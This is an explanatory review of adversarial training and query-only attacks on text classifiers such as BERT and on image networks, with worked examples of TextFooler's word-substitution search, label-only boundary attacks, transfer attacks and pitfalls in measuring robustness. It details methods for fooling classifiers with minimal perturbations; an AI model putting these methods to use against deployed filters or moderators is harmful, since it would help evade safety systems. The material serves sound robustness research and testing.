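# Query-only attacks on adversarially trained models, and what they show about testing NLP defences

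## Adversarial training and attackers who can only query a model

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still give it the original label. In image recognition, the alteration is usually faint noise spread over the pixels; in natural language processing (NLP), it is a change of wording or spelling. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", it rated the phrase as negative with 100% confidence.

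Adversarial training is the most common defence. During training, the developer looks for alterations to the input that cause the model to make errors, and trains it to label the altered texts correctly too. To find these alterations, the developer can use the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the model's error. Outsiders who attack a spam filter or a comment moderator rarely have gradients, but they can send texts and read the model's responses, so researchers call them query-only or black-box attackers. For text, a model hardened against attackers with gradients is often still vulnerable to query-only attackers because of what the training optimises.

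### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input written as a list of numbers, $y$ is its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution these pairs come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The model's parameters are $\theta$. The loss $L$ grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label. The alteration is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of alterations the attacker may make. For images, Mądry and colleagues let every pixel value change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$.

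The formula reads from the inside out. The inner maximisation takes one input and looks for the permitted alteration that raises the loss most, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimisation then adjusts $\theta$ so that the average of these worst losses comes down, which is the developer's problem. For the inner part, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

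$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the permitted set if the step has left it. After several such steps, the developer updates the model on the altered image as in ordinary training.

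If the loss is small for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, then no alteration in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the model. This guarantee holds only if the inner search comes close to the true worst case and the attacker uses only alterations in $\mathcal{S}$.

Mądry and colleagues had good evidence that the search was reliable. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attacker would do much better, and they expected attackers without gradients to do worse. Their hardened classifier for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest gradient-based attack and 64% against weaker black-box attacks. The method does not address the other condition, because the developer chooses $\mathcal{S}$ and the guarantee covers only the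 perturbations in it.

### Why the inner maximisation is hard for text

Unlike an image, a sentence usually stops being valid when a little noise is added to it. Text classifiers turn each word, or piece of a word, into a vector of numbers called an embedding, and gradients exist for those vectors. But almost no point on the line between the vectors for "good" and "fine" belongs to any word, so a gradient step from "good" produces a vector that nobody could enter as text, and the attacker has to choose from a list of real replacements.

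Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, count $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions of a text with $N$ words and $M$ possible substitutes for each. A sentence of 20 words with ten substitutes each has about $6.7\times10^{20}$, too many to search exhaustively. Even a heuristic search, they note, can need tens of thousands of runs of the model to produce one adversarial example, and the min-max objective requires a new one at every training update. They ran TextFooler, a well-known word-substitution attack, on 1,000 film reviews from the IMDB collection, which took 17,268 seconds. At that rate, one pass over the 20,000 reviews in their training set would take about four days.

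Replacing a word can also change a sentence's correct label, depending on the context, whereas a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a slight change in brightness. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, doubted that anyone could construct label-preserving replacements without having people check them. So for text it is hard both to find the worst member of $\mathcal{S}$ and to specify what $\mathcal{S}$ contains.

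### Three ways around it

The most direct way is to run an ordinary attack on some of the training texts and add the results, with their original labels, to the training set. In Yoo and Qi's version the developer minimises

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta,x,y), y)$$

where $A$ is the attack, $A(\theta,x,y)$ is the altered text that it returns, and $\alpha$ (here a weight, which they set to 1) balances clean texts against altered ones. They attack a fifth of the training set before each pass over the data, so that the altered texts keep up with the model's current weaknesses. They also make the attack cheaper by using gradients to decide which words to change first, a shortcut open to the developer and closed to a query-only attacker. With a lighter model for checking similarity of meaning as well, this cut the 17,268 seconds to 5,988.

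A major advantage of this scheme is that the model learns only from real text. Its weakness is that each training run uses only a handful of the enormous number of possible altered versions, all selected by one attack. Yoo and Qi observe that most earlier studies then tested the hardened model only against the attack that had produced its training examples, and they call the resulting improvement hardly surprising.

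A second approach shifts the embeddings, so the training inputs need not correspond to real text. If $X$ is the sequence of word vectors of a text, the developer trains on $X+\delta$, where $\delta$ may be any shift whose norm, or overall length, is at most $\varepsilon$. The permitted inputs form a ball around the original text in vector space, and PGD works in it just as it does for images. Training is slower because $K$ steps of PGD need $K$ forward and backward passes through the network for every update. Zhu and colleagues put the increase in running time at an order of magnitude.

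Their method, FreeLB, uses each backward pass both to improve the shift and to get the gradient for the model's parameters, which adds almost no computation. It accumulates these parameter gradients over all $K$ steps and updates the model once at the end, so the model learns from the shift at every step, not only the last. FreeLB still requires a lot of computation. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a competition system for logical reasoning whose developers used FreeLB on a base-size model but dropped it when they moved to a larger one, because a lighter method gave the same benefit there.

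Zhu and colleagues built FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not for security, and it raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They also argued that an attacker who moves embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who edits text, since the first can reach points where no word lies. This is true only within the ball, so training never covers a synonym whose vector lies farther than $\varepsilon$ from the original word's. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), which trains a detector on both shifted feature vectors and paraphrases by a language model, describes the shifts as "only very crude proxies" for real rewording.

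The third approach fits the region to the words. Suppose that a word has $T$ permitted substitutes, itself included, with vectors $v_1,\dots,v_T$. The model trains on points of the form

$$\hat v = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j = 1$$

These mixtures fill the convex hull of the substitutes, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. With three words, it is a triangle with a word at each corner. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, search the hull by gradient ascent on the weights $w_j$, in a method they call ASCC. Since a half-and-half mixture of two words corresponds to no text, they add a penalty that pushes nearly all the weight onto one word. In one of their comparisons, the penalty raised accuracy under a synonym attack called PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%.

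Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, instead sample points from the hull at random, then use gradients to move them towards higher loss. Their method, DNE, draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of weights that sum to one. Its settings determine whether the points fall near a corner of the hull or towards the middle. During training they enlarge the hull to include synonyms of synonyms, because once an attacker has replaced a word, the classifier uses the hull around the replacement, which may overlap little with the hull around the original. At test time DNE again draws several random mixtures for each text and combines the predictions.

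A comparison by Dong and colleagues on IMDB reviews shows how much the shape of the region matters. They attacked an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for sequences, with a genetic search that breeds successive generations of reworded texts. The undefended model classified 1.0% of the attacked reviews correctly. Training in a ball raised this to 20.1%, training in the smallest box around the synonyms to 64.7%, and training in the hull to 79.0%.

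Those figures somewhat overstate how well the hull works, because it is built from a list of allowed substitutions and the simulated attacker uses the same list. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) object that a real defender cannot control which synonyms an attacker uses, and their benchmark does not let defences use the attacker's list. The main advantage of a ball is that it needs no list.

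### What a query-only attacker gets back

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, groups query-only attackers mainly by how much they learn from each query.

A score-based attacker receives the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels. These probabilities are almost as useful as a rough gradient, because the attacker can make a small change and keep it if the probability of the correct label falls. The Square attack does this with images, pasting coloured squares at random places and keeping those that increase the model's error.

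A label-only attacker sees only the predicted label. Until the label flips, every query returns the same answer, so the attacker can't tell a change that almost succeeded from a useless one. Label-only attacks still exist, and those on images now need few queries. Mahmood and Rathbun cite one that needs 500 or fewer.

A transfer attacker works mostly offline, on their own model. In the original version, the attacker had part of the training data, queried the target for labels, and trained a substitute model on them. The attacker had access to all of the substitute's gradients and used it to build adversarial examples, then submitted these to the target, hoping that both models would make the same mistakes. Later versions don't need the original data.

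Most of the standard attacks on text are score-based. *destroR*, a 2025 study of Bangla text classifiers, still names two of them, TextFooler and BAE, as the standard baselines for black-box word substitution. BAE uses a language model to generate replacements that fit the context.

### The greedy search

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, whose search is typical of the field. In an invented example, an attacker wants a sentiment classifier to misjudge the sentence "A charming film with a clever script", which the classifier rates as positive with probability 0.94.

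| What the attacker sends | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.94 |
| The sentence without "charming" | 0.70 |
| The sentence without "clever" | 0.79 |
| The sentence without "script" | 0.91 |
| The sentence without "film" | 0.93 |
| "lovely" in place of "charming" | 0.90 |
| "pleasant" in place of "charming" | 0.81 |
| "delightful" in place of "charming" | 0.69 |
| "delightful" kept, "witty" in place of "clever" | 0.71 |
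| "delightful" kept, "ingenious" in place of "clever" | 0.58 |
| "delightful" kept, "smart" in place of "clever" | 0.43 |

The attacker first deletes one word at a time, skipping function words such as "a" and "with". Deleting "charming" changes the probability of "positive" most, by 0.24, followed by "clever" at 0.15, so the attacker works on the words in that order. Of the three replacements for "charming", "delightful" lowers the probability most, and the attacker keeps it. The label is still "positive", so the attacker moves on to "clever". Replacing it with "smart" lowers the probability below one half and flips the label. The attacker stops after eleven queries with "A delightful film with a smart script", which any reader would take as praise.

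TextFooler adds filters to this method. For each word, it considers up to 50 near-synonyms, discarding those that are a different part of speech and any that make the sentence too different in meaning from the original, as scored by a separate sentence-comparison model. When several replacements flip the label, it takes the one closest in meaning. When none lowers the probability of the original label, it leaves the word unchanged. Jin and colleagues used it to cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier on IMDB reviews, which average 215 words, from 90.9% to 13.6%. On average, they changed 6.1% of the words and used 1,134 queries per review.

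The search is called greedy because it never revises a choice. It fixes "delightful" before it has tried anything in place of "clever", although "pleasant" and "witty" together might have worked better. This makes it fast, and it also makes it miss things. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, measured how much by running different searches over the same permitted substitutions, against the same BERT classifier, on 1,000 Yelp reviews:

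| Search | Reviews successfully attacked | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 61 |
| Words ranked by deletion, as above | 33.7% | 189 |
| All words reconsidered at every step | 39.5% | 810 |
| The same, keeping the eight best versions at each step | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Particle swarm (a population of candidate texts that recombine) | 47.2% | 20,279 |

The particle swarm succeeded on 13.5 percentage points more reviews than the deletion-ranked search, so for at least that share an adversarial example was there to be found and the cheaper search did not find it. Had someone tested the model with the cheap search alone, those reviews would have counted as robust. Such false robustness is a standing risk of every score-based test, and it can be far larger than this when the model's probabilities hardly move at all, as happens with models of extreme confidence. (The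 ranking itself contributes less than one might think. In this comparison random order did nearly as well for a third of the queries, although with a looser set of substitutes on the same reviews it fell about 20 points behind.)

### Attack families, and why hardening does not carry over

An attacker can use the greedy search with different kinds of changes to a text. Morris and colleagues built their toolkit, TextAttack, on that observation. It is a Python library that assembles every attack from four parts: a goal, such as causing any wrong label; a set of constraints that an altered text must meet; a transformation that proposes changes; and a search method that chooses among them. At its release it offered 16 published attacks as ready-made recipes, and it can also generate altered texts during training. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms and DeepWordBug inserts, deletes and swaps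 letters, but in TextAttack both use the same greedy search with word ranking. Because researchers use the library so widely, they keep testing against the same attacks. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, point out that it covers only attacks from before 2021.

Attacks can be grouped into families by the kind of change they make. Word substitutions replace individual words, while character edits introduce deliberate typing errors. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, remark that a spell-checker catches many of these errors. Unicode look-alikes replace a letter with one from another alphabet that looks the same on screen but has a different character code. Rewriting changes whole sentences, for instance by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back. Some attacks mix families. TextBugger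 combines character edits with word swaps, though *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) removes the word swaps and adds its own recipe with look-alikes.

The min-max objective explains why a model can resist one family of attacks and fail against another. Training a classifier over the hull of synonyms for "charming" lowers the loss at "delightful", "lovely" and every mixture of them. If an attacker types "charmnig", a BERT-type model has no single vector for that string, so it splits the string into fragments, and none of their vectors need lie near the hull. A Cyrillic "а" in the middle of the word has a similar effect. A paraphrase changes the number and order of the words, so no word-by-word shift can describe it. All three changes lie outside $\mathcal{S}$, where the training objective did not require a low loss. The model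 may still resist them if what it learned extends that far, but this has to be tested.

The tests so far suggest that adversarial training protects best against changes similar to those used in training, and less against other kinds. Yoo and Qi found that models trained on substitutions from a synonym list also resisted substitutions proposed by a language model, and vice versa. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that training spam filters on a few kinds of edit also helps against other character edits, but much less against look-alikes. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that rank or score texts, such as those that order search results. Neither training with PGD on embeddings nor training on gradient-guided token swaps reliably helped these models against attackers who insert extra content into a text. Training on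 paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent gains, so training on a broad range of changes does not guarantee broad protection.

### Measuring the result

Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts and the model classifies 940 of them correctly before the attack, a clean accuracy of 94%. An attacker then tries to alter each of the 940 within the rules of one attack, and the model still classifies 190 correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly, here 190 out of 1,000, or 19%. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct texts that the attacker turned into errors, here 750 out of 940, or 79.8%.

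Some papers divide by all texts attempted. If that means all 1,000, the same experiment gives a success rate of 75%, and the model looks nearly five points more robust only because the denominator changed. A paper's wording does not always make clear which count it used. Li and colleagues define the rate by all texts attempted, but for an undefended BERT model they report 94.5% clean accuracy, 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler and a success rate of 79.6%. Dividing by the initially correct texts gives 79.8%, and dividing by all texts gives 75.4%, so they almost certainly left out the texts the model already got wrong.

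Success rate alone can also mislead when models differ in clean accuracy. An attack that reduces a model's correct classifications from 800 texts to the same 190 has a success rate of 76.3%. This lower rate makes the model look more robust, but it classifies no more texts correctly under attack and fewer without one. Each of these figures also applies only to the attack used to measure it. A model may classify a text correctly under TextFooler but not when a word is misspelled, so its accuracy against several attacks together can only be equal to or lower than its accuracy against any one of them.

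The last setting to choose is the query budget, the maximum number of queries the attacker may make for one text. Li and colleagues set it at 50 times the number of words, or about 2,200 queries for an average 44-word news item in the AG News dataset. They also let the attacker change at most 30% of the words in AG News items and 10% in the longer IMDB reviews. They justify the query limit by saying that almost no model stays accurate when the attacker can make unlimited queries. That is a fair reason for a limit, but it means that a published accuracy under attack depends on the query budget as well as the model. In their trial runs, population-based searches, which need the most queries, performed poorly under the limit, and Li and colleagues left them out of the benchmark. In the Yelp comparison, however, a population-based search found the most adversarial examples.

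## Label-only attacks on an adversarially trained image classifier

The query budget matters most when each query returns only a label. Researchers first made label-only attacks efficient on image classifiers. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021) argue in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* that adversarial training changes a classifier's geometry in a way that helps these attacks. Their measurements support a weaker claim than the one in the title.

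### Searching with labels alone

Suppose an attacker has a photograph that the classifier labels correctly. At 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, the photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the predicted label changes. The attacker wants the point closest to the photograph on the other side of that boundary. Distance is measured by the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

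The attacker starts from any image that the classifier labels differently from the photograph, such as random noise, and queries the midpoint between the two. If the midpoint is also labelled differently from the photograph, the boundary lies in the half nearer the photograph. Otherwise, it lies in the other half. Twenty halvings locate the boundary to within a millionth of the line's length. This point is usually far from the photograph, because the line's direction was arbitrary.

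A better direction is the boundary's normal vector, which is perpendicular to the surface. If the boundary is flat, the shortest route to it from the photograph runs along the normal. An attacker with gradients can compute this vector, but a label-only attacker has to estimate it. They add small random vectors $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_N$ to the boundary point $x_B$, query each result, and calculate

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i\,\eta_i}{\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i\,\eta_i\big\|_2}$$

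where $\rho_i$ is $1$ if $x_B+\eta_i$ gets a wrong label and $-1$ if it gets the right one. The minus sign reverses the vectors that fell on the correct side, so that all of them point across the boundary. Their sideways parts mostly cancel and their parts along the normal add up. The attacker uses $\hat w$ to reach a closer boundary point and then repeats the whole procedure from there.

The cancellation is slow in so many dimensions. Even on a perfectly flat boundary, 1,000 Gaussian random vectors give a direction about 86 degrees away from the true normal. An attacker who follows that direction from the photograph reaches the boundary at about 15 times the minimum distance. With 10,000 vectors, the angle is still about 78 degrees and the distance is about five times the minimum.

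### How far three attacks rely on a flat boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use the boundary's normal. The attacker takes a random step that keeps the distance to the photograph constant, then a small step towards the photograph, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. Near a flat boundary, about half of the random sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the attacker shortens the steps. So the boundary has to be roughly flat only over the length of one step, and the attacker keeps checking that it is. But the random walk uses a great many queries.

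The HopSkipJump method, from *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), adds the estimate of the normal. The attacker steps from the boundary point along $\hat w$ into the wrongly labelled region, then uses binary search to find the boundary again on the way back towards the photograph. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the method to classifiers with random outputs, the step in round $t$ is the current distance to the photograph divided by $\sqrt t$, and the number of random vectors grows in proportion to $\sqrt t$. The estimate depends on the boundary being nearly flat around $x_B$, but the attacker does not assume it is flat all the way to the point nearest the photograph.

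*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) makes that stronger assumption, replacing the boundary with a flat plane through $x_B$. The attacker returns to the original photograph and moves along $\hat w$ until the label changes. If the boundary were flat and the normal exact, one round would find the nearest adversarial example. Real boundaries curve, so the attacker runs several rounds. Each round uses about 40% more queries than the one before, because errors in the early rounds do less harm. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) points out that on a strongly curved boundary, the line along the normal may miss the wrongly labelled region altogether.

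Both teams tested these attacks on a regular ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with photographs from the ImageNet collection. The figures are the median distances between the photograph and the best adversarial example found:

| Attack and source | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack (Rahmati and colleagues, 2020) | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 |
| HopSkipJump (Rahmati and colleagues, 2020) | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
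| GeoDA, all directions (Rahmati and colleagues, 2020) | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| GeoDA, smooth patterns only (Rahmati and colleagues, 2020) | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| HopSkipJump (Reza and colleagues) | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| GeoDA, smooth patterns only (Reza and colleagues) | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 |

The version of GeoDA with smooth patterns draws its random vectors from a smaller space of slowly varying changes, which makes the normal easier to estimate. The two teams agree that GeoDA leads at 1,000 queries but disagree about larger query budgets. Reza and colleagues found that GeoDA and HopSkipJump were level at 7,500 queries and that HopSkipJump was ahead after that.

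### The regular and the hardened network

In the 2021 study, Rahmati and colleagues ran all three attacks on a regular ResNet-50 and on one hardened by the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. They used 300 ImageNet photographs that both networks classified correctly. To measure how much the hardening helped, they defined the robustness gain as

$$\eta = \frac{\ell_2^{\text{robust}}}{\ell_2^{\text{regular}}}$$

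the size of the perturbation needed to fool the hardened network divided by the size needed for the regular one. (This $\eta$ has nothing to do with the random vectors above.) A gain of 1 would mean that hardening had achieved nothing.

For comparison, they used DeepFool, a white-box attack, which has full access to the model. DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation, moves the image to the approximation's decision boundary, and repeats until the network's label changes. On 1,000 photographs, it needed a perturbation of 0.209 for the regular network and 3.618 for the hardened one, about 17 times as large. Even the larger perturbation is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading it evenly over the photograph changes each value by less than 1% of its range.

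Rahmati and colleagues plot the label-only results as curves without listing the values. At every query budget, the attacks needed larger perturbations on the hardened network than on the regular one. But the gain was lower than DeepFool's 17, and it fell further when the attacker had fewer queries. HopSkipJump and GeoDA did about equally well on the regular network. On the hardened one, GeoDA found much smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump with the same number of queries.

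They conclude that adversarial training helps least in the most realistic setting, where the attacker knows least. In their explanation, the training moves the decision boundary away from the photographs, which makes every attack harder, but also flattens it. On a flat boundary, the normals at different points are nearly parallel, so an estimate of the normal at a distant point is still useful close to the photograph. GeoDA relies most on flatness, so it should gain most from this effect.

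DeepFool's results support part of this. Its median number of rounds fell from four on the regular network to two on the hardened one, and its maximum fell from 15 to four, so a linear approximation evidently describes the hardened network better. But DeepFool uses exact gradients, so these results do not show that the normal is easier to estimate from labels.

The mathematics of GeoDA shows where flatness could help. Let $r$ be the smallest distance from the photograph to the boundary, $r_0$ the distance at the start and $\hat r_T$ the distance after $T$ rounds, with $N_i$ queries in round $i$. In the GeoDA paper, Rahmati and colleagues show that, with high probability,

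$$\hat r_T - r \;\le\; \lambda^T (r_0-r) \;+\; \gamma\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\lambda^{T-i}\,r_i}{\sqrt{N_i}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the distance in round $i$, $\gamma$ depends on the random vectors, and $\lambda < 1$ is the rate at which the rounds reduce the error. The term with $r_0$ comes from curvature, and the sum comes from estimating normals with a limited number of queries. On a flatter boundary, the attacker needs fewer rounds and can use more queries for each estimate. But the sum remains even on a perfectly flat boundary, and it can be most of the error when the attacker has few queries.

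### Why the gain falls with fewer queries

The lower gain does not by itself show that hardening works less well against label-only attackers. An attacker who runs out of queries has not yet reached the nearest boundary point on either network, so both perturbations are larger than necessary. This overshoot can bring the ratio down without any change in flatness. Suppose the nearest adversarial examples lie at distances of 0.2 and 3.6, close to the DeepFool figures, and the attack overshoots by the same amount on both networks:

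| Overshoot | Regular network | Hardened network | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 13.6 | 1.3 |

An overshoot of 3 is realistic. Reza and colleagues found that HopSkipJump's median perturbation on the regular ResNet-50 was 3.76 with 5,000 queries, compared with 0.209 for DeepFool. The GeoDA paper gives DeepFool only 0.026 on this architecture, which would make the overshoot slightly larger. In every row of the table, fooling the hardened network takes a perturbation exactly 3.4 units larger than fooling the regular one, and only the ratio between the two perturbations changes.

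The overshoot need not be equal on the two networks. If the attacker's estimate is off by the same angle on two flat boundaries, both distances grow by the same factor and the gain stays at 18. A falling gain therefore means that the overshoot on the hardened network is smaller in proportion to the minimum distance. Flatness could cause this, but so could an unfinished search still near its starting point, if the starting points lie at similar distances for the two networks. Measuring the angle between the estimated and true normals on both networks would be one way to separate these explanations, but Rahmati and colleagues do not report that angle.

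GeoDA's advantage on the hardened network is better evidence for flatness, because an overshoot common to all attacks would not favour one of them. Some doubt remains because the 2021 paper does not say whether GeoDA used all directions or only smooth patterns, and a hardened network might be more sensitive to smooth patterns. The tie on the regular network also depends on the budget and on who ran the test, as the earlier comparison shows. Reza and colleagues later tested their own attack, CGBA, on a hardened ResNet-50 with 200 photographs, and it did much better than the older attacks. They offer flatness as "one plausible explanation", but CGBA also beat HopSkipJump and GeoDA by a wide margin on the regular network.

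The ratio is also the wrong measure for a defender, who usually needs to know whether an attacker can fool the model with a change too small for people to notice. If people notice any change larger than 3, the attacker in the example can fool the regular network unnoticed once the overshoot drops below 2.8, but can't do the same to the hardened network with any number of queries.

### The wider benchmark of 2019

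In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) had already tested 16 image models, most of them defended, against 15 attacks, including four that use probabilities and two that use only labels. Models adversarially trained with PGD were the most robust overall. They also resisted $\ell_2$ perturbations, although they had been trained on perturbations that limit the largest change to any single pixel value.

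Their results for the small CIFAR-10 photographs make it possible to calculate robustness gains for other kinds of attack. The benchmark lists the median perturbation needed, measured by the largest change to any pixel value. The score-based attacks had up to 20,000 queries:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Regular model | PGD-hardened model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradients, one step | 0.005 | 0.039 | 8 |
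| BIM | Gradients, many steps | 0.002 | 0.030 | 15 |
| NES | Probabilities | 0.004 | 0.048 | 12 |
| SPSA | Probabilities | 0.003 | 0.042 | 14 |
| NATTACK | Probabilities | 0.002 | 0.030 | 15 |

The gains are approximate, because the benchmark rounds the perturbations to three decimals and compares published models, not a matched pair. Still, NATTACK produced the same gain as the strongest gradient-based attack without seeing any gradients. It also left the hardened model with almost the same accuracy, 48.6% against 48.3%, when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. FGSM has full access to the model but takes only one step, and its gain is the lowest of the five, so a weak search can produce a low gain even with full access. These attackers saw more than labels, and CIFAR-10 photographs have only 3,072 values to search over, so the figures don't rule out a special effect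 on label-only attacks.

The two label-only attacks in the benchmark were the Boundary Attack and an evolutionary search. Defences that add randomness resisted both well, because random answers mislead an attacker about where the boundary is. Brendel and colleagues had expected label-only attacks to cope better with randomness than other attacks do. RSE, a CIFAR-10 defence, averages predictions over random noise inside the network. It kept 79.7% accuracy against NES but only 23.5% against BIM, which averaged its gradients over the noise. Judged by NES alone, RSE would seem much more robust than the PGD-hardened model, which kept 65.5%, but against BIM RSE was less than half as accurate. This is the false robustness described earlier, caused here by unreliable answers.

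### Measuring the flatness directly

More recent work confirms that adversarial training flattens boundaries. Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimated curvature from labels alone by fitting circles to the boundary between successive points of an attack. For perturbations of size 30 to 40 on ImageNet, the average logarithm of the curvature was 3.24 for a regular ResNet-50 and between 0.17 and 0.80 for three adversarially trained ones, which is at least a tenfold difference in curvature. The difference was much smaller farther from the original image, with averages of 3.44 and 2.10 to 2.36 for perturbations of size 70 to 80.

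Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature with full access to the networks, at boundary points around 50 CIFAR-10 test images. They too found that hardening moves the boundary away and flattens it, more so near the images than far from them. The flattening was less pronounced in random directions than in directions chosen because the boundary is close there.

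Both details limit the explanation by Rahmati and colleagues. Label-only attackers estimate the normal with random vectors, and after few queries they are still far from the photograph, where hardening flattens the boundary least. If flatness were the main reason for the low gain, the gain should be lowest close to the photograph, after many queries. Rahmati and colleagues found the opposite, which an unfinished search explains more easily. This is not a decisive test, because the later measurements come from other networks and, in Sun's case, from attacks that aimed at a particular wrong label.

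A flatter boundary does not always make an attack faster, either. Sun ran the estimation for 40 rounds on the regular ImageNet network and 60 on the hardened ones, citing their different speeds of convergence. Sun also found that the boundary is flatter when the attacker accepts any wrong label than when the attacker wants a particular one. Most attacks converge faster in the first case, but that task is easier anyway, and Sun warns against treating curvature as a simple measure of an attack's speed or success.

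The best evidence that curvature affects label-only attacks comes from Reza and colleagues, who designed one version of CGBA for flat boundaries and another, CGBA-H, for curved ones. With 5,000 queries on a regular ResNet-50, the two needed perturbations of almost the same size, 1.44 and 1.51, when any wrong label counted. When the attacker wanted a particular label, the version for flat boundaries needed a perturbation of 41.71 and CGBA-H only 21.83. Choosing an attack that suits the boundary can therefore greatly reduce the perturbation needed, which may well be why GeoDA succeeded on the hardened network. A tester who had used only HopSkipJump would have overestimated that network's robustness.

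### No boundary to follow in text

None of this automatically carries over to text. The points between word vectors do not correspond to any text, so an attacker cannot use binary search to find the boundary or small random vectors to estimate its orientation. A text classifier does have a continuous boundary in its embedding space, and training on shifted embeddings might flatten it, but a query-only attacker cannot probe that boundary at arbitrary points.

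A label-only attacker could instead start with a heavily reworded review that gets the wrong label, then restore the original words one at a time while the label stays wrong. This resembles the walk towards the photograph, but its success depends on which replacement words are available and how they interact. A hardened text classifier might make this search easier or harder, and finding out which requires testing attacks on text.

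## Adversarial examples built on one hardened model and used on another

A transfer attacker searches for adversarial examples using the gradients of their own surrogate model, and needs the target only to check whether the examples work. The target's query limits and uninformative answers therefore do not hinder the search.

Success depends on how the gradients of the two models compare. Let $g^s$ and $g^t$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss for the same image. One PGD step on the surrogate shifts pixel value $j$ by $\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g^s_j)$, which changes the target's loss by approximately

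$$\alpha\sum_j \mathrm{sgn}(g^s_j)\,g^t_j$$

Changing a pixel to raise the source model's loss also raises the target's loss if the two models' gradients have the same sign at that pixel, and lowers it if the signs differ. If the signs are unrelated, these effects mostly cancel and the attack fails.

Experiments on images suggest that a hardened model can be a good surrogate, even though it is difficult to fool.

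### Transfer between 36 image architectures

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, prepared standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 image architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They hardened the models with a variant of PGD training that needs less compute, changing pixel values by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Testing all 72 models against each other would have taken too much compute, so they measured transfer with four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions.

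The attack, MIG, could change each pixel value by up to 16. It averages gradients over 20 copies of the image, from almost black to full brightness, which helps its examples transfer between architectures. These are the targets' average accuracies on 2,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Surrogate | Hardened targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered photographs) | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |
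| Hardened | 13.2% | 26.6% |

Adversarial examples built on hardened surrogates lowered accuracy more than those built on standard surrogates, against both kinds of target. The difference was 35 points against hardened targets, where the hardened surrogate did better in all 32 pairings of architectures. It was six points against standard targets, where the standard surrogate did better in five of the 32 pairings. Four of those five paired closely related architectures, such as a small and a large DenseNet.

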